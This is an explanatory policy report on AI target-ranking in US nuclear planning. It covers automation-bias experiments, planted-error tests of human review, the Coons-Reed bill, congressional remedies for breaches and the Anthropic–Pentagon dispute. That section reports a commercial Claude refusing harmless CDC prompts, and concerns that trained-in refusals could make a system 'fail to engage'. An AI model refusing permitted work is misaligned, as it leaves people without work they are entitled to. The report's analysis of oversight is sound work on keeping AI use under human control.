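One rerun would be hard to interpret because planners disagree with one another even without software. Two would be much better because they could be compared with each other. Suppose two teams work separately by hand, each choosing 200 targets from the same 1,000 sites, and agree on 160. If the original list, made with the tool, also shares about 160 targets with each team's list, the tool made no more difference than a change of staff would have. If it shares only 110 with each, the tool probably affected dozens of choices.

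A large difference is good evidence that the software influences selection but weak evidence that it makes selection worse, since the software may have found sites the teams overlooked. A small difference doesn't show that the software is harmless, because both teams may have read the same mistaken intelligence report, and removing the ranking tool doesn't remove AI-written text from earlier in the process.

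Reruns are also hard to do, because someone has to review all 1,000 sites by hand, and planners who remember the original case can't take part. An easier method is to have planners record their own judgement before they see the software's, and then count how often they change it. Researchers study automation bias in much the same way.

### What experiments have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice and described its source as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in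 testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater knowledge makes them more careful.

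These percentages include switches to correct advice, which are sensible, so they are not error rates. Many participants also had good reason to accept help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, about what guessing would produce. The people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The results at the top of the knowledge scale come from few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

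In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

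Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which is probably too high. The 702 civilians played five easier rounds each, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so there were roughly 1,580 such trials. They count 1,592, so they seem to have included nearly every such trial, even those in which people already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The 8.3% and 18.2% may likewise be too low, because people who started with the same wrong answer as the AI could not switch to it. An inspector who borrows the design should count only the cases in which the planner and the software disagreed at first.

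The cadets paid attention to how well tested the source was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Good training should produce this sensitivity, but it could also make planners less inclined to question a tool that has official approval. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied, so a ranking tool that is nearly always right may be the hardest kind to supervise.

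Applying any of these percentages to STRATCOM would be a mistake. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, and they faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Their task was fairly similar to that of an officer who has seconds to classify a radar track, but not to that of a planner who has weeks to study a bunker. The experiments also measured only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to look for something because the software did not flag it. Such errors of omission are the main worry with the 750 excluded sites.

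Two naval incidents, neither involving modern AI, suggest that training does not guarantee sound judgement. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet and fired at a second one. A Navy investigation found that people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on technology instead of judgement, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman’s Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025). Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite failure in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

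The evidence on younger staff is also mixed. According to Outlook India, several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, but the young cadets did better than civilians their age. Both may be right, since the sources were giving impressions and the cadets were doing a laboratory task. STRATCOM's own staff would have to be tested to know how well they catch errors.

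### Planting errors

In an exercise, the inspector could put known errors into a copy of the planning system, to keep them out of any real plan, and count how many the staff catch. One altered record might make the tool list a closed factory as an active command post, and another might make it omit a site that belongs near the top. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags.

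To say with 95% confidence that staff catch at least 90% of errors, an inspector needs to test them on at least 29 errors, even if they miss none. This assumes that each catch is independent of the others, so that staff who catch a share *p* of errors have a *pⁿ* chance of catching *n* in a row. Staff who catch 90% would have a 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, chance of catching all 29, and staff with a lower catch rate would have a smaller chance.

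Showing with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 99% takes 299 catches in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. If there is a single miss, the test needs many more trials.

| Catch rate to support, at 95% confidence | Errors needed if staff catch all of them | Errors needed if staff miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

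A good team can easily fail this test. A team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so a miss doesn't prove that the team catches fewer than 90%. The inspector should decide on the number of errors and the allowed misses in advance, to avoid being tempted to keep testing until the result looks right.

Whether catching 90% of errors is good enough depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 10 of the 250 sites it forwards are mistakes, staff who catch 90% will leave one on the list on average. That seems like too many for a nuclear target list, but showing that staff catch 99% would require planting about six errors a week for a year.

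The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are independent and realistic. Planting the same mistake 29 times is little more than one test, and staff who know they are being tested will look harder than usual. The inspector can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Crisis planning needs separate trials, because a team that catches nearly every error when it has a month may catch very few in five minutes.

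Staff could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation, so the inspector also has to include correct recommendations and count how many the staff reject.

The case of the Chinese ship is weak evidence that human checks work, though supporters of AI could fairly cite it because officials caught the error. By the same arithmetic, one catch out of one supports a catch rate of only 5% or more. Even that is generous, because uncaught errors do not become news stories about close calls. The military also has not made public which checks it applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a procedure worked or someone happened to be suspicious.

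### Time, information and authority

An inspector can measure each element of meaningful human control (time, information and authority), though none of the measures is conclusive.

The easiest test is review time. If one officer approves 250 files in two hours, each file gets about 29 seconds, which is enough to check a name and a location but not to weigh the intelligence. A very short review time can therefore show that no real review took place, but a long one is much weaker evidence that one did, since the officer may have been doing something else. Software that saves time doesn't necessarily leave more time for checking. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts are under pressure to produce reports more quickly as AI spreads, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

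The inspector could test whether the officer had enough information by picking a few sites without warning and asking why each is on the list, or why site 251 is not. An officer who can't answer from the material on the screen did not have enough information to reject the tool's output. A fluent answer is less reliable evidence, because people are good at inventing reasons for choices they did not really make.

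An officer's authority to reject a recommendation is harder to observe. The inspector would look for cases in which an officer did so and find out what happened next. If accepting takes one click while rejecting takes a written justification and a colonel's approval, few officers will reject anything. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Retraining the operators would not fix that, because the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote the procedures.

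Rejection rates are easy to misread, although they are already in the logs. If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, one officer might study them all and reject exactly those 20. Another, who wants to look diligent, might reject 20 at random, which would catch 0.4 errors on average. Both officers would sign the list and have a rejection rate of 2%.

A low rejection rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that planners are inattentive. The rate becomes useful once someone has independently measured how often the tool is wrong. If tests show that 5% of its recommendations are mistaken and planners reject only 1%, they are missing at least four-fifths of the mistakes, even if every rejection is correct.

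### The testing duties in the Coons-Reed bill

The Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate would require mainly those checks that take place before a system enters service. The under secretary of defense for research and engineering would have to review each covered system before prototyping or formal development, and again before the military fields it. The second review would have to verify that the system's interfaces, procedures and training "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.

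The bill's use of "demonstrated" is promising, because an exercise with planted errors would be a good demonstration. But the bill does not specify a method or a passing score, so a single session with one attentive officer might satisfy it.

The bill also sorts systems into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines these levels by risk. A Level 2 weapon, for example, is one that would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety if it failed. The definitions do not specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either level, so an inspector could use them to identify the riskier systems but not to check whether people exercise enough judgment over them.

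Each verification would last three years, and a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would count as verified too. Three years is reasonable for a missile, but if a supplier updated the ranking tool's model every month, one verification could cover 36 versions. Even if each version closely resembled the one before it, the last could differ greatly from the first.

Other provisions would reduce this problem. Before fielding a system, the Pentagon would need a way to monitor changes in the system's data, environment and use. It would also have to test changes made after the initial operational tests, as its director of operational test and evaluation considered appropriate. How much this helped would depend largely on how often the director asked for a new test. Planted-error results for an old version might not hold for a new one. A programme that planted two errors a week would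 take almost three years to reach 299, and could end up with a precise catch rate for software no longer in use.

The ranking tool might be exempt from all of these requirements. The bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the reviews, and the director's testing duties apply only to systems that the bill's general policy covers. A Pentagon lawyer would surely argue that planning software is exempt. A decent reply is that the exemption appears in a list of "categories of autonomous weapon systems", which can't include a program that is not a weapon system, and that the bill elsewhere applies its reviews to AI capabilities separately from weapons. The drafters could resolve the ambiguity by stating that the exemption does not cover AI used in planning the use of force.

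The director would have to ensure that the systems the bill does cover work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". For a ranking tool, that would mean testing it against an enemy who builds decoys or disguises a command post so that the site drops below the cut-off. The director would also have to ensure that trained operators can readily understand the interface and that the analysis covers unanticipated behaviour. These duties are sensible, and they match the inspector's work better than the under secretary's reviews do, because they deal with how the system performs in use.

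The director's office is the Pentagon's main source of operational testing independent of the programmes being tested. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. The proposal came in the same year as the Senate committee's plan to give the office these duties. Congress can reject the cut, and the committee's plan makes little sense unless it does. With a third of its money, the office would probably have to rely on tests by the armed services or by STRATCOM itself, which would have an interest in finding that its own officers were paying attention. The office would do better to test a few systems thoroughly, starting with those that nuclear planners use, because it would learn almost nothing about any of 29 tools by planting one error in each.

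## What can be done about a breach

Suppose Congress has enacted Gillibrand's ban on using AI for "the selection of targets". A year later, an inspector general tells a committee that STRATCOM is still using its ranking tool. The Pentagon replies that its lawyers approved the tool because an officer signs the final list, but the committee thinks the lawyers are wrong.

Congress cannot switch the tool off directly, so it has to pressure the people who can. The available remedies differ greatly in who can start them and how fast they work.

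| Remedy | Who can start it | Legal basis | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing | A committee chair | Congress's power to investigate | Days or weeks |
| Subpoena | A committee majority | The same power, backed by contempt charges | Weeks if officials comply, years if they don't |
| Antideficiency Act finding | The Pentagon, or congressional auditors | Title 31 of the US Code | Months or years |
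| Fencing | Both chambers, usually with the president's signature | Congress's control of spending | Until the next annual act |
| Hold on a nomination | One senator | Senate custom | The same day |
| Military discipline | A commander | Uniform Code of Military Justice | Weeks or months |
| Lawsuit | Someone with a concrete injury | The Constitution and various statutes | Often years |

### Hearings and subpoenas

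The easiest step is for the committee to call STRATCOM's commander to a closed hearing and ask what the tool does. That may be enough, because the Pentagon needs the committee's goodwill every year and a commander may decide that one ranking tool isn't worth a quarrel. Knowingly giving Congress a false answer is also a crime.

If the commander won't hand over the logs or the legal opinion, the committee can issue a subpoena. Defying one is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. It has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold documents over which the president has claimed executive privilege. The committee can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. In October 2011 a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department records about Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun trafficking, and it took until January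 2016 for a judge to order the department to release many of the disputed documents. House subpoenas also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so an official with a weak case can wait for the subpoena to expire.

The committee could also subpoena the tool's supplier, whose invoices and version records might show what STRATCOM bought. That became more awkward in late 2026, when President Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work and to work with it on those requests, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A contractor that wants more government business would probably consult the White House before answering a committee.

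Publicity is usually a congressional committee's best tool, but it is hard to use when the facts are secret. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Sen. Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Few members would do the same with nuclear planning, and their chamber could punish them for it.

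### Funding bans and the Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not made available. An official who breaks it can be suspended without pay or lose their job, and one who does so knowingly and wilfully can be fined up to $5,000 and imprisoned for up to two years. The head of the agency must report each violation to the president and Congress.

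Congress added criminal penalties to the Antideficiency Act more than a century ago, and the Justice Department appears never to have prosecuted anyone under them. In 2014 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon had broken the act by spending $988,400 to transfer five Guantánamo detainees without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. The Pentagon disagreed, and no one was prosecuted. The duty to report has had more effect than the threat of prison, because agencies report violations every year. But an agency reports only what it accepts as a violation, and the Pentagon's lawyers have approved the ranking tool, so the Pentagon is unlikely to report its use.

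It is also doubtful that the act would apply, because Gillibrand's clause forbids a use of AI and does not mention money. GAO reads the act as covering spending bans in any statute, while the Justice Department has read it more narrowly when a ban is outside an appropriations act. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating in the annual defence spending bill that no funds may be used for AI that selects nuclear targets. That ban would cover the planners' salaries as well as the software, so it would still apply if the Pentagon had already paid for the licence.

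The obvious place for this wording would be the Senate Appropriations Committee's latest spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft dated 15 November. Two press summaries, MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), mention no clause on AI and nuclear weapons. This is only weak evidence that the bill has none, because such a clause would normally be in the general provisions, most of which summaries skip. They do mention section 8127, which limits the use of funds for contracts awarded without competition, so the bill already uses this kind of restriction for another purpose.

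The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that other bills fund nuclear weapons programmes. These are mainly the Energy Department's warhead programmes, so a ban on AI in STRATCOM's planning would still belong in the defence bill. As of mid-November, the committee had not scheduled a meeting to debate the draft, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

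### Fences and holds

Fencing means withholding part of a budget until an agency does what the law requires. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of the Senate committee's FY2027 defence policy bill gives two current examples. Section 1514 would cut the Air Force secretary's travel funds by 15% until the service gives Congress an overdue strategy for maintaining its Minuteman III missiles. Section 1533 would restrict the travel funds of the under secretary for research and engineering until the Pentagon delivers an independent report on space-based interceptors.

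Neither fence is law. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill in July, when it voted 50 to 46 in favor, short of the 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

A travel fence, which withholds part of an official's travel budget until a condition is met, is a modest penalty that annoys a senior official without harming the forces. It suits a late report particularly well because everyone can see whether the report has arrived. It is harder for a committee to see whether STRATCOM has stopped using a tool, so the committee would do better to demand evidence, such as the logs, instead of a promise to comply. Congress did something similar in the FY2026 act, when it withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats.

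Timing is the main weakness. If the committee discovered the tool in February, it could write a fence into its bill in early summer, but the fence would probably not become law until December. The president could also veto the bill. Withholding money from STRATCOM's planning systems would put more pressure on the command than a travel fence, but it could also delay repairs and security work that nobody objects to.

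Any senator can act faster by placing a hold on a nomination, which means refusing to let the Senate approve it by unanimous consent. The leadership can still bring the nominee to a vote, but each vote takes time. In 2023 Sen. Tommy Tuberville delayed more than 400 military promotions for months over the Pentagon's policy of paying for travel to obtain abortions. The Pentagon kept the policy, and Tuberville dropped most of the holds in December.

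A senator with a narrower demand, such as a briefing on one tool, might do better, since the Pentagon could agree without changing a major policy. The chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, who will be a Democrat from January, has more power than a senator with a hold because the chair can decline to schedule a nominee's hearing.

### Military discipline

Officers who use the tool are subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces. Article 92 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful order or neglect a duty, and violating a general order is punishable by up to two years' confinement. Commanders, not Congress, decide whether to start such a case, and in this example a senior commander probably approved the tool.

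The charge would be much easier to prove if STRATCOM's classified orders had repeated the ban. Otherwise a prosecutor would first have to prove that the lawyers were wrong. An officer could also argue that a superior had ordered the work, which is a good defence unless the officer knew the order was illegal or any sensible person would have known. Many planners are civilians or contractors. Military law doesn't normally cover them in peacetime, but their employers can dismiss them.

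Removing people from their posts is quicker than prosecuting them. In August 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and by October the Air Force had relieved several commanders. The following June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's two top leaders, partly because the service had handled nuclear weapons poorly. But the crews and commanders had broken procedures that the Air Force wanted them to follow. STRATCOM's planners would be using the tool because their superiors wanted them to, so nobody above them would have much reason to punish them.

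### Why lawsuits usually fail

Most lawsuits over the tool would fail for lack of standing, because plaintiffs must show a concrete injury and a secret target list has not yet injured anyone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared secret surveillance, because they could not show that the government was going to intercept their communications. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing too. A committee can sue to enforce a subpoena, but winning would get it documents, not an order to switch off the tool.

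Judges also avoid deciding political questions, which they regard as matters for the president and Congress. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the US government linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to judge whether the attack had been a mistake. A claim about the ranking tool would be somewhat stronger on this point, because courts routinely interpret statutes and would not have to decide whether any target was well chosen.

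The state secrets privilege could still end the case. It lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge may dismiss a lawsuit that cannot go on without that evidence. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Residents argued that the Navy had to assess the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. Because the Navy could neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there, the Court held that its compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". The legal duty remained, but no court could check whether the Navy had met it, and the same could easily happen with a ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

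Judges can move quickly when a relevant fact is public and a law gives outsiders a right to information. Hegseth set up Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology, on 30 September 2026. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November under a law requiring openness from federal advisory committees. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that by 23 November a judge had ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records. The lawsuit remains undecided. The groups could bring it because Hegseth had announced the panel, but STRATCOM would not announce a ranking tool.

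### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

If a private company made the model inside the tool, the company might refuse to let STRATCOM use it illegally. The closest real test is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, although the dispute was not about nuclear planning.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither restriction would have stopped planners from using Claude to rank nuclear targets for an officer to approve.

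On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave them three days to agree, or the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The agency that builds and maintains American nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

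Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the law behind one designation, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary", did not fit a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms.

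On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). That designation rests on a broader law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive.

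The difference between the laws explains only part of the conflict, because the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington majority found that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. In remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms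 ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in Lin's account. Lin's permanent injunction stands, but the designation that the appeals court upheld also stands, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government argues that a company may turn down military business but should not sell the military an essential system and then control its lawful use. Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that such control creates operational uncertainty. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. That would be unworkable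 in nuclear command, where a president with less than ten minutes to decide cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Company executives are also not accountable to voters, who can remove a president.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and that its limits reflected what Claude could do reliably. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

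The government's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to ban the company from other contractors' defence work. The argument also applies only to lawful uses. If Congress had banned AI from selecting nuclear targets, a supplier that refused to provide AI for that purpose would be following the law, not overruling the military.

The California ruling also confirms that a supplier would rarely learn of a breach. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Anthropic therefore could not disable a planning tool in a crisis, but it also cannot police its own contract. Asking questions is risky too, because one of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, even though chief executive Dario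 Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

A supplier could instead train its model to refuse nuclear targeting, which would work on a secret network without anyone having to report a breach. The appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" because of restrictions built in through training.

But trained refusals would not reliably enforce the ban. A planner could ask the model to rank 1,000 buildings by military importance without mentioning nuclear weapons. The model might also refuse harmless work, as a commercial version of Claude did in 2025 when it rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. And after the appeals court's ruling, a supplier that built in such refusals would risk exclusion, even if it only meant to prevent illegal use. The Pentagon could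 then buy a more compliant model from a competitor.

### When nobody reports the breach

If the inspector general never found the tool, the committee would have no reason to call a hearing about it or hold up a nominee, and no document to subpoena. Nobody would sue, and the Pentagon would not report an Antideficiency Act violation that its lawyers did not recognise.

Harsher penalties would help very little. Suppose, for illustration, that one breach in 20 is discovered and that one in ten of those leads to an official's dismissal. An official who commits a breach then has a one in 200 chance of being dismissed. Making dismissal certain after discovery would raise the chance to one in 20, but the other 19 breaches would continue because nobody would know about them.

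Clear military orders are the most useful of these remedies against a hidden breach. Most officers follow orders even when they don't expect an inspection, so an order that describes the ranking tool and forbids its use would probably stop most planners from using it. But this depends on commanders being willing to issue the order, and it would not stop one who had decided to ignore the ban.

Congress could also make one of its remedies automatic, for instance by withholding part of STRATCOM's travel budget every year until the commander signed a statement about the AI used in nuclear planning. The committee would receive the statement even if it did not suspect a breach, and a commander who knowingly signed a false one would risk prosecution. The commander should have to certify a specific fact, such as that no software removed a site from consideration before a named person had reviewed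 it. A statement that STRATCOM "complies with the ban" would be almost worthless, because the commander could honestly sign it by relying on a lawyer's narrow reading of "selection".

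## What happened when earlier laws restricted secret programmes

No public evidence shows how a restriction on AI affects nuclear planning, and Congress has not yet enacted one that forbids anything. The closest evidence comes from seven earlier laws that limited secret or sensitive work. In four cases, officials continued much of what Congress had tried to stop, at least for a time. In the other three, there is no public sign of a breach, though this does not prove compliance.

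### The Boland amendments

In the early 1980s the CIA armed the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Rep. Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a series of limits on this aid. The first, a December 1982 amendment, barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". Officials said their purpose was only to stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued. According to a White House legal memo in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* files, a visiting congressman heard the American ambassador to Honduras call the amendment "a legal triviality".

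Congress wrote a much stronger version in October 1984, after learning that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. It barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency or entity "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua "directly or indirectly". CIA headquarters then ordered its field stations to "cease and desist" from any support.

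That order is unusually good evidence that a statute stopped a secret agency from doing something. The effect faded, though. On ten occasions in 1986, under a looser version of the law, the CIA passed on information for the contras' supply drops. Its lawyers thought this was legal, but its inspector general doubted it.

Meanwhile the main work had moved to the White House. President Reagan had told aides to keep the contras together "body and soul", and the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, took over the job. U.S. Congress' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) describes how the staff secretly raised $34 million from other countries and $2.7 million from private donors. Lt. Col. Oliver North, a member of the staff, directed a private network with its own planes, pilots, airfield, ship and Swiss bank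 accounts.

The legal argument for this was that the council's staff was not an "entity" involved in intelligence. The president's Intelligence Oversight Board agreed, as the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) recounts, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban did cover the staff. The board conceded that the ban might have applied to North personally, because the Pentagon paid his salary. The amendment also restricted funds rather than conduct, so officials could argue that they were free to use money Congress had never provided.

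Newspapers reported the staff's role in the summer of 1985. National security adviser Robert McFarlane assured committees of Congress that the staff was obeying the letter and spirit of the law, and the matter went no further for a year. Then, on 5 October 1986, Nicaraguan forces shot down one of the supply planes and captured an American crewman. Seven weeks later a Justice Department official found a memo that North had failed to shred. It showed that profits from secret arms sales to Iran were going to the contras.

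The independent counsel who investigated the affair concluded that the support had violated the Boland amendment, according to a summary in North Carolina State University's *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*. By then the policy had changed, since Congress had approved $100 million for the contras in the same month the plane went down. In 1991 Congress required the president to approve covert actions in writing, whichever part of the government carried them out, which closed part of the gap North had used.

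### Total Information Awareness

The second case is closer to AI because it involved restrictions on software. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Total Information Awareness, a programme to research ways of searching large databases for signs of terrorist plots. John Poindexter, who had been Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, ran it. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* reports that the Pentagon asked for $169.2 million for the component programmes in 2004.

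Privacy groups objected, and in September 2003 Congress cut off the programme's funding. Section 8131 of the defence spending act, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), applied to funds in "this or any other Act". It covered the programme under either of its names, any successor, and the individual components that DARPA had developed. Congress also shut down Poindexter's former office, which had housed the programme.

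The funding ban was broad, but the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. A classified annex described these tools. The agencies could deploy them only for lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens.

IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* reported at the time that eight projects from Poindexter's office stayed openly at DARPA, with a requested budget of $51.2 million. David Sobel, a privacy lawyer, told the magazine that closing the office does not end government data-mining efforts but "drives them underground".

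Sobel was right about at least two of the main components. In February 2006, National Journal's *TIA Lives On* revealed that both had moved to a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The prototype that tied the tools together was renamed "Basketball". A contractor's executive had told subcontractors in an email that "a new sponsor has come forward", and a colleague reminded staff to refer to the old programme as terminated. The second project, Genoa II, was renamed "Topsail". In October 2005 a contractor won $3.7 million for work on Topsail, to develop "decision-support aids" for intelligence analysts and policy staff.

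The reporter found the link partly by comparing documents. The Pentagon's description of Basketball used exactly the same phrase as the original contract for the prototype, and its description of Topsail was nearly identical to the one for Genoa II. Investigators could use the same method on AI contracts, though it would become less useful once contractors learned to reword their descriptions.

None of this proves that anyone broke the law, since Congress had written the exemption and some members presumably knew what was in the annex. Yet in 2006 Sen. Ron Wyden, an Intelligence Committee member who had led the effort to close the programme, was still asking whether its projects had moved elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they did not know. Gen. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, offered to answer in closed session. By then Topsail was about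 to end for lack of funds, according to the Air Force laboratory that managed its contracts.

### The surveillance law after September 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence, and it made surveillance outside the law a crime. The best evidence that the NSA took this seriously is an answer its director, Hayden, gave just after the attacks of September 2001. The White House asked him whether the agency could do more against terrorism, and he replied that it could do nothing more within its existing authority, according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies.

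President Bush then authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders, and approved other activities that stayed secret for longer. He renewed the authorisation about every 45 days. For the first year and a half, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who knew of the programme. Yoo wrote that the 1978 law could not restrict the president's power to protect national security, and that Congress had not clearly stated that it wished to restrict that power.

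The statute contained something close to such a statement. One section let the president authorise surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war, which strongly suggests that the court's role would resume after that. Yoo's memo did not mention this section or the 1952 steel seizure case, which also weakened his argument.

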